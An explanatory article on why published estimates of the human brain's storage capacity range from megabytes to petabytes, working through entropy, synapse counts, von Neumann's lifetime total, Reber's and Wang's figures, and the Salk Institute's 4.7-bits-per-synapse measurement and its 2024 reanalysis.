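# How Much Can the Human Brain Store? Why Estimates in Bytes Differ by Orders of Magnitude, and What They Can Predict About Machines

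## What storage capacity means for a computer and for a brain

The storage capacity of the human brain is the amount of information it can hold. Scientists and journalists usually state it in bits or bytes, and their estimates range from megabytes to petabytes. Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) estimated that a normal adult retains around 10^9 bits from experience, or 125 megabytes. The Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), a press release about tissue from rat brains, gave "at least a petabyte", eight million times as much. Reber's *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, a psychologist's reply to a magazine reader, gives 2.5 petabytes. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, settles on 10 to 100 terabytes, mainly because the journalist Forrest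 Wickman reported in 2012 that most computational neuroscientists guess in that range.

All of these estimates are cited as the capacity of the brain. Landauer was more careful, calling his quantity "functional information content" and contrasting it with the brain's "hardware" capacity. But *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) presented the same number to general readers as the capacity of human memory, and as a better estimate of the quantity others had tried to calculate by counting synapses. Whether the small number conflicts with the large ones depends on what each one measures.

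### Bits, bytes and their multiples

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, adopted the word from the statistician J. W. Tukey and applied it to hardware. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and N relays can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible arrangements and the base-2 logarithm of 2^N is N.

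A byte is eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 possibilities. Computers commonly use one byte for each letter or space of plain English text. Bits and bytes are easy to confuse. Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* (2016) first gave the storage of a synapse as 4.7 bytes, which the magazine then corrected to 4.7 bits, an eighth as much.

Above the kilobyte, which is 1,000 bytes, each prefix multiplies the one before it by a thousand.

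| Unit | Bytes | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Megabyte | 10^6 | the text of two novels |
| Gigabyte | 10^9 | a little over an hour of recorded television |
| Terabyte | 10^12 | an eighth of a large home hard drive of 2016 |
| Petabyte | 10^15 | 125 of those hard drives, or about 137 years of continuous television |

The novels here have 100,000 words each, with five or six characters per word, including the space. The television figures come from Reber's comparison, in which 2.5 petabytes hold three million hours of programmes. The 8-terabyte drive comes from KSL's *Human memory capacity comparable to entire Internet, study shows*, a news report on the Salk result. Some engineers count in powers of two instead, so their "kilobyte" has 1,024 bytes. HPE's *Prefixes for Binary and Decimal Multiples* warns storage customers that the difference grows with each prefix. It reaches about 13 per cent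 at the petabyte, which hardly matters for estimates that differ by a factor of millions.

### How much information a message carries

The space that a text takes up on a disk is one thing and the information in it is another. Suppose that someone picks one of the 26 letters of the alphabet, each equally likely, and a second person has to find out which by asking yes-or-no questions. Four questions can separate 16 letters and five can separate 32, so the answer lies in between: log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits. If some letters are more common than others, the average falls, because the questioner can ask about the common ones early. The general formula is

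H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th letter and the sum runs over all of them. H, which Shannon called entropy, is the average number of bits per letter under the most efficient code.

Shannon estimated this for real text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Using the actual frequencies of English letters reduces the 4.70 bits per letter to 4.14. Knowing the preceding letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the two preceding letters reduces it to about 3.3. To account for longer context, he had people guess a text letter by letter. In one passage of 129 characters, the reader guessed 89 correctly at the first attempt. From such experiments he concluded that, with up to 100 letters of context, ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word, a 100,000-word novel therefore takes up about 550 kilobytes as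 plain characters but contains only about 56 kilobytes of information.

The result matters for memory because how well readers guess depends on what they already know. Someone who has heard a proverb before gets almost no new information from reading it, but gets a good deal from a telephone number. So nobody can tell from the page alone how many bits a reader would have to store to remember it. Reber gives this as one reason the brain's capacity is hard to calculate: "we do not know how to measure the size of a memory."

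The same arithmetic works for anything that can be in one of several distinguishable states. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, the research behind the Salk press release, counted 26 distinguishable strengths at synapses in the rat brain. This happens to match the number of letters in the alphabet, so it gives the same 4.7 bits, again assuming that all 26 are equally common.

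### Why a disk has one figure

A hard disk's manufacturer can print a single capacity on the label because engineers designed the disk to have one. They divide the surface into a fixed number of cells. They decide which physical states of a cell count as 0 and which as 1, and make those states different enough that the reading head seldom misreads one as the other. Each block of cells has an address, so the computer can return to exactly where it stored something, and writing a file at one address doesn't change the files at other addresses.

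A disk's advertised capacity leaves out the cells that hold check data, which the drive uses to repair the occasional misread bit. Up to that capacity, the user gets back exactly what was stored. Bartol and colleagues open their paper with this standard, defining the information in a computer as the number of bits "that can be stored and recovered".

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses. It sends the pulses along a fibre called the axon and receives signals from other neurons on branches called dendrites. The junction between one neuron's axon and another's dendrite is a synapse. When a pulse arrives there, the axon may release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a pulse of its own. A single neuron can have thousands of synapses, and AI Impacts estimates that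 a human brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 of them.

Synapses differ in strength, which is how much an arriving pulse affects the receiving cell. Large synapses are stronger than small ones. Strength also changes with experience, depending on when the two connected neurons fire relative to each other, and most neuroscientists think lasting changes in strength are the traces that experiences leave behind. This suggests estimating the brain's storage capacity by treating each synapse as a memory cell and multiplying the number of synapses by the amount each can store.

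In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman describe the synaptic view as dominant and well supported but still lacking conclusive evidence. Mu-ming Poo and colleagues were more confident in 2016, claiming "a clear consensus" that specific assemblies of synapses hold the record of a memory. Yet the abstract of *What is memory?*, a forum Poo contributed to that year, calls the mechanism of memory one of the great unsolved problems of biology.

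Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this claim, and 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. They disagreed about how much detail one would have to measure to read a memory out of a brain, and about whether a perfect static picture would be enough. Of those surveyed, 45.6 per cent thought that one could in principle extract a specific memory from such a picture, and 32.1 per cent thought not. About 7 per cent of the general neuroscientists invited and 12 per cent of the specialists replied, so the percentages are rough. Many other parts of the brain might store memories, instead of synapses or alongside them, including the ion channels that set how readily a whole neuron fires, chemical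 modifications inside the cell, and the insulating sheath around axons. If any of these holds part of a memory, counting synapses would leave that part out.

Synapses are not permanent either. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites measurements in adult rodents of the turnover of dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit: up to 15 per cent a day in sensory cortex and 5 per cent a day in motor cortex. Cold makes the spines of some neurons disappear, and they return in the same places on rewarming. As Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out, people keep their long-term memories through surgery under deep cooling, which makes it doubtful that spine positions alone store a memory.

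Nobody has found a system of addresses in the brain. People retrieve a memory from a cue, often a fragment of the memory, such as a smell or half of a name. The nearest thing to reading by location comes from experiments since 2012 in which researchers tag certain neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, and later switch them on with light, which forces the animal to recall one particular memory. The tagged neurons are a group of cells rather than a slot reserved for one item, since on the usual view, as Reber describes it, each neuron helps with many memories at a time.

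Reading a synapse is also unreliable. According to the Salk Institute, a signal at a synapse in the hippocampus typically activates the receiving neuron only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, so one signal reveals little about the synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that reaching the precision they found would require averaging signals over several minutes. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) analyses synapses that have a limited number of strengths. In these synapses, writing new memories automatically overwrites old ones, so their capacity depends on how old and faint a memory can be and still count as stored.

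Synapses in the Salk tissue vary in size by a factor of 60, and because nobody designed their states, a researcher has to decide how far apart two sizes must be to count as different. Bartol and colleagues found 26 strengths under a criterion that lets an ideal observer tell neighbouring ones apart 69 per cent of the time, and about 23 under a stricter criterion of 76 per cent. The difference is small, but a disk's capacity does not depend on its user's choice of criterion.

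### Four quantities in one notebook

A storage device has a single capacity on its label, but a store that nobody designed has several. A notebook of 100 pages, with room for 2,000 letters on each, can illustrate this.

The notebook's *raw capacity* is the number of bits needed to specify everything that could be on its pages, whether or not anyone can use it all. If it has 200,000 places for letters, and each can hold any of 26 letters, each place takes about 4.7 bits and the total is about 940,000 bits, or 118 kilobytes. The result depends on the choice to count letters. Counting black and white printer's dots instead, at 300 to the inch on A5 paper, gives about 430 million bits for the same notebook, more than 400 times as many. An estimate of the brain's raw capacity depends on a similar choice, whether to describe the brain down to its synapses or down to the molecules inside them.

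*Retrievable capacity* is the amount the owner can write down and later read back reliably. If the pages smudge and she writes every line twice to be safe, the same notebook keeps only 470,000 bits for her. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes this distinction for synapses. Counting the possible strengths and locations of a synapse gives an upper bound, which an ideal observer with direct access to the synapse could trivially reach. A network of neurons has no such access, so the information has to come out through the firing of its cells.

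*Learned content* is the information the owner has put in and kept. If she has filled thirty pages with ordinary English, they hold 60,000 letters at about one bit each, or about 60,000 bits. A new notebook has the same raw capacity but no learned content, and one filled with a single sentence copied over and over has almost none.

The *information rate* is the number of bits taken in, kept or expressed per second. At one letter per second, she writes about one bit per second, and the thirty pages took her nearly 17 hours. The total stored is the rate multiplied by the time, minus whatever she has erased since.

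The largest of these totals is about 7,000 times the smallest, but none of them is a mistake. Measured in the same units, learned content cannot exceed retrievable capacity, and retrievable capacity cannot exceed raw capacity. The same brain could therefore have a petabyte of raw capacity and 125 megabytes of learned content. Landauer speculated that people can recall things flexibly and creatively because they have much more hardware than they need for storage.

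Each published estimate for the brain measures one of these four quantities, whatever it is called. Multiplying the number of synapses by some number of bits gives a raw capacity. Models of how networks of neurons recall patterns estimate retrievable capacity, and memory tests like those Landauer analysed measure learned content. A few totals are rates added up over time. John von Neumann's early figure of 10^20 bits, as Merkle describes it, was an estimate of all the nerve impulses in the brain over a lifetime, and most of those impulses may have left no lasting trace.

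## Totals from counting nerve impulses, synapses and connections

### A lifetime of nerve signals

The mathematician John von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, got his figure of about 10^20 bits by estimating how much information enters the nervous system during a lifetime and supposing that all of it stays there. He started from receptors, the nerve cells that respond to stimuli such as light, sound or pressure. A standard receptor seems to accept about 14 distinct impressions per second, and he counted each one as a bit. He allowed 10^10 nerve cells and a life of 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

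10^10 cells × 14 bits per second × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

Von Neumann's total is 35,000 petabytes. To reach it, he had to assume that every nerve cell is in effect a receptor, and that "there is no true forgetting in the nervous system". He thought an impression could leave the centre of attention, but that nothing would erase it. He mentioned some evidence for this without saying what it was. He offered the total only as a rough orientation, and wrote that his contemporaries knew as little about the nature and location of memory as the Greeks who suspected that the mind was in the diaphragm.

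Landauer and Merkle both describe von Neumann's figure as the sum of all nerve impulses in a lifetime, but his own wording is closer to the sum of all the input the cells receive.

Treating every cell as a receptor inflates the total. Most neurons get their signals from other neurons, so a message from the eye that passes through five cells is counted five times. Counting only what arrives from outside gives a far lower total. In the manuscript *Information content of human intelligence and life*, Smith (2006) put the input from the eyes at 3 million bits per second. Over 16 hours a day for 70 years, this makes about 4 × 10^15 bits, and Smith thought the other senses could at most double it. Von Neumann's total is about 35,000 times the doubled figure.

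The rate is uncertain too. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites an estimate of 5.52 × 10^16 bits per second for the information in the brain's nerve impulses, about 400,000 times von Neumann's 1.4 × 10^11. Over his 2 × 10^9 seconds, this rate would give a total of about 10^26 bits, but the higher total would not mean that people remember more.

Von Neumann compared his result with the computers of his time, which typically had about 10^4 active elements and a memory of 10^5 to 10^6 bits. He thought it reasonable that the brain, a much bigger machine, would have a much bigger memory. But by his own numbers, the brain has about a million times as many active elements as the computer and at least 10^14 times as much memory. Thirty years later, Merkle judged von Neumann's memory estimate "almost certainly larger than the true answer".

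### One byte for every synapse

Counting synapses gives a total that doesn't depend on how long a person lives. Landauer noted in 1986 that the most commonly quoted figure for the size of human memory was an old estimate of the number of synapses in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Using it that way assumes that each synapse stores one bit.

The popular figure of 100 terabytes comes from the same kind of sum. Wickman, the journalist on whom AI Impacts relied, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each:

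10^11 neurons × 1,000 synapses per neuron = 10^14 synapses

Wickman then wrote that this makes "100 trillion data points, or about 100 terabytes of information". He added that the calculation assumes one byte per synapse, which could be too high or too low. The Dish's blog post *The Human Mind's Raw Capacity* quoted the calculation without this warning, while Gizmodo's *If your brain were a computer* repeated both.

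A byte per synapse assumes that each synapse has 256 distinguishable strengths and that all of them are equally common. Wickman gave no measurement to support 256, which comes from the standard unit of computer storage. At one bit per synapse, the same 10^14 synapses hold 12.5 terabytes, and at the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured in rats, they hold about 59 terabytes.

A reader who commented on AI Impacts' page pointed out that some strengths are easier for a synapse to reach than others, so they are not equally common. The strength of one synapse also depends on its neighbours, so two synapses may store less than twice as much as one. And a synapse may use its whole range of strengths just to keep its own cell from becoming overactive, which would leave no capacity for storing learned facts. These objections all reduce the total. AI Impacts lists similar ones, but also notes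 that some information may be stored outside the synapses, which would increase the total.

AI Impacts nevertheless adopted Wickman's range of 10 to 100 terabytes, on a page published in 2015 and last updated in 2020. In the passage it quotes, Wickman also mentions guesses from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes, but names no neuroscientist and cites no survey. AI Impacts also applied his method to its own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and got 180 to 320 terabytes, entirely above the range it adopted. It could not tell whether the experts disagreed about the number of synapses or the bits in each, so it had no way to correct their range and kept it as the common view.

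### How many neurons and synapses there are

Wickman's 100 billion neurons is an old round number. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and that researchers then settled on 100 billion around 1991 without any clear study behind it. The 86 billion figure that has since replaced it comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. The researchers broke up the tissue of each brain into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted those that carried a protein typical of neurons. They found between 79 and 95 billion neurons per brain.

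Four brains are too few to estimate the average precisely. Goriely, a mathematician, calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion neurons. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found 62 to 72 billion, so all five had fewer neurons than any of the men's brains. The women's brains were lighter on average, which might explain the gap, but the heavier brains among them did not have more neurons. The women were also older than the men, but researchers now think that normal ageing removes few neurons from the cortex. Goriely could not explain the difference and concluded that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has.

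The differences among the nine counts hardly matter for an estimate of storage. The highest is only about one and a half times the lowest, while the choice between a bit and a byte changes the total by a factor of eight.

The number of synapses is less certain. AI Impacts' count implies 2,100 to 3,700 synapses per neuron if there are 86 billion neurons. Smith used 2 × 10^14 synapses in all, and Merkle found estimates from 10^13 to 10^15. Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron can also count every synapse twice, because each one belongs to both the neuron that sends the signal and the neuron that receives it. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product for this reason, which would reduce Wickman's total from 100 terabytes to 50. The halving is right only if his 1,000 connections per neuron include both incoming and outgoing ones, which he didn't specify.

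An average per neuron also hides a large difference between parts of the brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19 per cent, in the cerebral cortex. The three studies it compares give average cortical counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each, individuals differed by 100 per cent or more. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to coordinate movement. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, these two structures together contain the vast majority of the brain's neurons.

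Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which typically receive only about four inputs each, whereas a neuron in the cortex receives thousands. So the cortex probably has most of the synapses, though it has only about a fifth of the neurons. For example, 16 billion cortical neurons with 10,000 synapses each would have 1.6 × 10^14. If the other 70 billion neurons averaged 100 each, they would add 7 × 10^12, or about 4 per cent more. Wickman's figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron fits neither group, although his total of 10^14 is within a factor of about three of AI Impacts' count.

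The table gives the storage that follows from each synapse count, in terabytes, under three assumptions about what one synapse holds.

| Synapses | Where the count comes from | 1 bit each | 4.7 bits each | 1 byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Merkle, low end | 1.25 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 10^14 | Wickman | 12.5 | 59 | 100 |
| 1.8 × 10^14 | AI Impacts, low end | 22.5 | 106 | 180 |
| 3.2 × 10^14 | AI Impacts, high end | 40 | 188 | 320 |
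| 10^15 | Merkle, high end | 125 | 588 | 1,000 |

The largest entry is 800 times the smallest, though every entry comes from the same multiplication. These are all raw capacities, which the brain could use in full only if it could set and read each synapse independently.

### Neurons that share memories

Reber's estimate of 2.5 petabytes is 25 times the popular figure, although he started with a hundredth as many neurons. He wrote that the human brain has about one billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, which makes a trillion connections. Every modern count of the brain's neurons is far higher than one billion. *Sci-hype* (2012), a blog post that calls his estimate "very dubious", charitably interprets the billion as the number of neurons that hold memories of facts, but in Reber's printed answer it is the number in the whole brain.

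Reber wrote that the brain would have only a few gigabytes of space if each neuron could help store just one memory. But neurons "combine so that each one helps with many memories at a time", which he said raises the capacity exponentially, to around 2.5 petabytes. He gave no formula for this increase and no source for the 2.5-petabyte figure.

Storing 2.5 petabytes in a trillion connections would require 2,500 bytes, or 20,000 bits, per connection. If the information were in the strengths of the connections, each would need 2^20,000 distinguishable strengths. With AI Impacts' larger synapse count, the figure falls to between 62 and 111 bits per synapse, still at least thirteen times what Bartol and colleagues measured.

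Reber was right that neurons share memories, and sharing does have an exponential effect, but the effect is on the number of patterns the neurons can form. If each of ten neurons stands for a single memory, they can represent ten memories. If a memory is instead a pattern in which five of the ten are active, there are 252 possible patterns, so the same cells can represent many more memories. But specifying which pattern is present takes only log₂ 252, or about 8 bits.

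To remember several patterns, the group needs a record of them, which is usually thought to be stored in the connections. Ten neurons that each connect to the other nine have 90 connections. At one bit each, these have room for eleven patterns written out in full, not all 252. Because patterns can share neurons, the eleven can come from a much longer list, but sharing doesn't add any room.

Gizmodo, which reported Reber's figure alongside the 100 terabytes, noted that the same fact could instead mean the brain stores less than a count of separate synapses suggests, if several synapses have to cooperate to convey one piece of information.

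Reber himself seems to have put little weight on such totals. In *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, Scientific American's report on the Salk result, he said that any analysis of the number of neurons will suggest a tremendous capacity, and that capacity is not the reason people forget.

A recent model of the energy that the brain spends on computation predicts an even larger theoretical maximum of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, or 7,480 petabytes, according to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*. Divided by AI Impacts' range of synapse counts, that is 23 to 42 kilobytes per synapse. The strength of a synapse cannot plausibly hold that much, so the limit would have to include much finer detail.

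### A count of arrangements reported as bits

The largest figure in the literature is 10^8432 bits, which Wang, Liu and Wang (2003) presented in *Discovering the Capacity of Human Memory*. They argued that the brain represents knowledge in the synaptic connections between neurons rather than in the neurons themselves.

The number matches the answer to a simple question. Suppose that one neuron is to connect to 1,000 others, and that there are 10^11 to choose from. The number of possible sets of partners is

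n! / (s! (n − s)!), with n = 10^11 and s = 1,000

where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Because n is so much larger than s, this is almost exactly n^s divided by s!. Here n^s is 10^11,000 and 1,000! is about 10^2,568, so the result is 10^8,432, the same exponent as in the paper.

Wang and colleagues mistook 10^8,432, the number of ways one neuron can choose its 1,000 partners, for a number of bits. The number of bits needed to specify the choice is the base-2 logarithm of that figure, about 28,000, or 3.5 kilobytes. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2.8 × 10^15 bits, or 350 terabytes. Their figure also covers only one neuron. The number of possible wirings of the whole brain is 10^8,432 raised to the power 10^11.

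In the *Independent*, *Brain beats all computers* (Dobson, 2003) compared this mistaken capacity figure with the roughly 10^12 bytes of the biggest computers and concluded that forecasters who expected computers to overtake the brain had got it "hopelessly wrong". But if possible arrangements count as capacity for the brain, they must count for computers too. A 3.5-kilobyte file, about two typed pages, has 10^8,432 possible contents, and a one-terabyte disk has about 10^2,400,000,000,000. By this measure, the computers of 2003 were far ahead of the single neuron whose arrangements Wang and colleagues had counted.

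When Techdirt's *Brain Still Has A Bit More Memory Than Computers* (2003) repeated the figure, now in bytes, one commenter objected that the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms and that physicists put its total storage capacity at about 10^120 bits. Another defended the researchers, saying they were counting the possible states of the connections, not the amount of material. That is what they did, and it is why their result is not in bits. The first commenter answered that the physical limit follows from entropy and applies however the brain encodes its information.

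The abstract of Wang (2007), *The OAR Model of Neural Informatics for Internal Knowledge Representation*, describes the estimate as "rigorously" made. One index of economics papers omits the superscript and lists the estimate as 108,432 bits, which is less than 14 kilobytes.

### The information in the wiring

Once converted to bits, the calculation by Wang and colleagues is a reasonable first estimate of how much information it takes to describe which neurons connect to which. It gives 350 terabytes, or 28 bits per synapse. Adding the strength of each synapse, at 4.7 bits, would bring the total to about 410 terabytes, most of which still describes the wiring.

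*the brain and the web*, a blog post, reaches a similar total by calculating the size of a list of connections stored in a computer. With 10 billion neurons, each neuron's serial number takes 34 bits. Each neuron has a list of 10,000 entries, and each entry holds a partner's serial number and 6 bits for the strength of the connection. This makes 5 bytes per synapse and 500 terabytes for the brain. The post also allows 90 bits for each neuron's position in space, which it says adds up to 120 megabytes. The correct figure is about 110 gigabytes, which is still negligible next to 500 terabytes. The list also records each neuron's partners in a particular order, which carries no meaning. Leaving out the order reduces the total to about 340 terabytes.

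Neurons in the cortex connect mostly to others nearby, but all of these calculations use an equal probability of connection to every other neuron in the brain. Predictable connections carry less information, just as predictable letters do in English text. If each neuron chose its 1,000 partners from a million candidates instead of 10^11, the information would fall from 28 bits per synapse to about 11, and the total to about 140 terabytes.

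Smith puts human DNA at 5.8 × 10^9 bits, about two millionths of the 2.8 × 10^15 bits needed to describe the brain's wiring under Wang and colleagues' assumptions. The genes therefore cannot specify the connections one by one, and the remaining detail must come from experience or from accidents of growth. Only the part that comes from experience is memory, so a brain with completely random connections would hold no memories even though its wiring would take the most bits to describe.

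*Why Does the Cortex Have Such a Vast Storage Capacity?* (2024) treats the physical trace of a memory as a connected subgraph, a set of neurons joined by their connections. It uses a probabilistic model of the cortex and theorems from graph theory to argue that such sets are easy to form, and concludes that the potential capacity is immense. But the number of possible sets is again a count of arrangements, and how many memories a brain can keep depends on how many of those sets can coexist without disturbing one another.

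### The size of a scan

Discussions of the brain's capacity sometimes also cite the amount of data in a scan of it. To map the wiring, researchers cut tissue into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. NHA Health's *making sense of neuroscience*, a popular account, puts the images of one cubic millimetre of brain tissue at about 2,000 terabytes.

If 10^14 synapses were spread evenly through a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres, the same cubic millimetre would contain about 74 million of them. At a byte each they would hold 74 megabytes, so the images are some 27 million times as large as the popular estimate of what the tissue stores. The two figures are compatible because most of what a microscope records is the shape of membranes and the insides of cells. Similarly, a photograph of a handwritten page with only 2,000 letters can take up several megabytes because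 the file also records the grain of the paper.

The size of a scan of the same tissue also depends on the microscope. NHA Health also reports an estimate by the microscopist Denk that images of a whole human brain would come to about 200 exabytes (200,000 petabytes). Dividing this by the volume of the brain gives about 150 terabytes per cubic millimetre, less than a tenth of the other figure, presumably because the two estimates assume images of different sharpness.

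Brain recordings grow with time, as von Neumann's total did. The Kavli Foundation's *The BRAIN Initiative* describes plans for instruments that would measure the activity of a million neurons 1,000 times per second. At one byte per measurement, they would produce a gigabyte every second and roughly 100 terabytes a day. One day's recording from about a hundred-thousandth of the brain's neurons would therefore be as large as the popular estimate of the whole brain's storage capacity.

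## The Salk Institute's 4.7 bits per synapse and the petabyte claim

Most estimates of the brain's storage capacity multiply the number of synapses by a guess at how much one synapse can store. Bartol and colleagues instead measured this in a tiny block of rat brain and got 4.7 bits per synapse. The Salk Institute's press release about the result, in January 2016, also claimed a capacity of at least a petabyte for the whole brain. The measurement was careful, but it supports a much smaller total.

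### Two synapses with one history

The number of strengths a synapse can use to store information depends on how precisely the brain sets them. If the same experience can leave a synapse at strength 10 or 14, the difference between 10 and 14 cannot record anything about experience. Ideally, one would measure this precision by comparing two synapses with identical histories.

Bartol and colleagues realised that this sometimes happens naturally in the brain. An axon occasionally forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive every pulse that travels along the axon, and both sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so they share the same history of activity in both cells. If experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely that strength is set.

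The tissue came from area CA1 of the hippocampus in young adult rats. The researchers reconstructed a block measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres from electron microscope images of very thin slices. It contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines that lay completely inside the block. Nobody can measure the strength of a synapse in dead tissue, so the researchers measured the volume of the spine's head, the bulb at its tip, which tends to be larger where the synapse is stronger.

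They found 13 pairs in the block. Three of these came from a single axon terminal that touched three spines, a large one between two smaller ones. The researchers excluded these three pairs because they suspected the spines had competed for one supply of neurotransmitter, and said that including them would not change the estimate much. The remaining ten pairs, plus seven from two other rats, made 17.

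The two heads in each pair were nearly the same size, whether large or small. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 pairs drawn at random from the block would match this well only once in 5,000 attempts. They also compared 127 pairs of spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, and those were no more alike than random pairs.

### From pairs to 26 sizes

For each pair, the researchers calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median was 0.083, which the Salk Institute described as a difference in size of "only about eight percent". But the standard deviation of two numbers, in its simplest form, is half the gap between them. By that formula, a pair with a coefficient of 0.083 has one head about 18 per cent larger than the other.

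Bartol and colleagues then estimated how many distinct sizes fit between the smallest head and the largest if each size is blurred by this amount. They treated each size as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.083 times its mean, and spaced the curves so that neighbours overlapped by 31 per cent. With this spacing, a spine's size is closest to its own curve's mean 69 per cent of the time, a threshold borrowed from psychological experiments on perception.

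A bell curve has 69 per cent of its area within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Neighbouring means must therefore be twice that far apart:

2 × 1.015 × 0.083 = 0.1685

Each size is thus about 1.17 times the one below. The largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest, so the number of sizes is the number of such steps needed to multiply up to 60:

log 60 / log 1.1685 = 26.3

The base-2 logarithm of 26.3 is 4.72, which gives 4.7 bits per synapse.

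The last step takes a logarithm, so large changes in the measured variation or the threshold affect the answer only a little. Doubling the variation to 0.166 gives about 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits. Keeping the original variation but raising the threshold from 69 to 95 per cent also gives about 14 sizes, or 3.9 bits.

The doubled variation is probably closer to the truth than the original figure. A standard deviation calculated from only two values tends to be too low, and for pairs drawn from a bell curve, the median of the simple standard deviation is only 0.48 times the real one. If Bartol and colleagues used the simple formula, as a later paper's figures suggest, their median of 0.083 implies a real variation of about 0.17. In that case, 14 sizes and 3.8 bits would be the better result of their method.

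A more awkward problem is that the formula never gives zero. The 127 pairs on different dendrites, which matched no better than chance, had a coefficient of 0.39. The formula turns this into seven sizes and 2.8 bits, although the size of one spine in such a pair doesn't help predict the size of the other. In a later paper, the same group wrote that a complete absence of precision would mean that synapses store no information. A measure that met this condition would compare the matched pairs with random ones. The matched pairs vary about a fifth as much, and narrowing the possibilities to a fifth gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. This rough figure measures what the shared history adds, whereas 4.7 bits also includes the wide range of sizes found in any mixture of spines.

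### Why a strength takes so long to read

The precision of the pairs is surprising because hippocampal synapses are so unreliable. A synapse's strength depends in large part on how often it releases neurotransmitter when a pulse arrives. If it releases only a tenth of the time, measuring that rate accurately takes many pulses, just as measuring the bias of a coin takes many tosses.

For a synapse that releases neurotransmitter with probability p, the number of pulses needed to bring the coefficient of variation down to a given value is

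n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

With a CV of 0.083 and a release probability p of 0.1, n is 1,306 pulses. An axon firing once per second takes nearly 22 minutes to send that many, and one firing 25 times per second takes 52 seconds. If p is 0.5, n falls to 145, and the slow axon needs about two and a half minutes and the fast one about six seconds. Strong synapses have a higher p than weak ones, so they need less time.

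Bartol and colleagues used this calculation to estimate how long a synapse must average over its inputs before its size can settle so precisely. They suggested that the enzyme CaMKII does this averaging by responding to calcium entering the spine and adding up the signals over minutes to hours. But the same statistics apply to any cell that has to estimate a synapse's strength from the pulses the synapse transmits.

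The times could be too long or too short. One of the referees, whose comments eLife published with the paper, objected that a burst of pulses can raise the release probability a good deal, which would reduce the noise. The researchers agreed and described their figure as a rough upper limit on the number of pulses. The paper calls the times lower bounds, however, because the calculation includes only one of the about ten sources of variability it lists.

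The press release went further than either. In it, Bartol described synapses as moving up or down by one size every 2 to 20 minutes. The tissue shows each spine at only one moment, so nobody in this study saw a synapse change size, and the times were calculated with the formula.

### The 2024 reanalysis

Three of the 2015 paper's seven researchers returned to the block with a different method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They used 288 spines and only the 10 pairs found in the block. Their median coefficient of variation was 0.12, up from 0.083 in 2015. Most of the increase comes from a change of formula. The 2024 paper used the standard correction for small samples, which multiplies the result for a pair by √2, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117.

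Samavat and colleagues sorted the spines into bins by head size instead of fitting bell curves into the range. The first bin held the smallest head and every head that differed from it by a coefficient of variation below 0.12. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and so on up to the largest. This gave 24 occupied bins, plus or minus about five.

They then counted the spines in each bin and applied Shannon's entropy formula. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits. But the spines were unevenly spread, with 36 in the fullest bin, three times its even share. The entropy was therefore 4.1 bits, equivalent to about 17 equally common sizes.

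The new method is less sensitive than the 2015 method to the occasional giant spine. An older study of the same region had found a spine head with a volume of 0.55 cubic micrometres. Adding it to the sample raises the new method's count from 24 bins to 25, and the 2015 method's from 26 sizes to 39. Part of that jump comes from extending the 2015 calculation from the spines in pairs, which had a 60-fold range, to all the spines in the block, which have a 163-fold range.

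But the bins are narrow compared with the noise. Each is as wide as the median difference within a pair, so in about half of the pairs, two synapses with the same history differ by more than a bin's width and count as having different strengths. The figure of 4.1 bits therefore measures how varied the spine sizes are, but the method doesn't show how much of that variety records experience.

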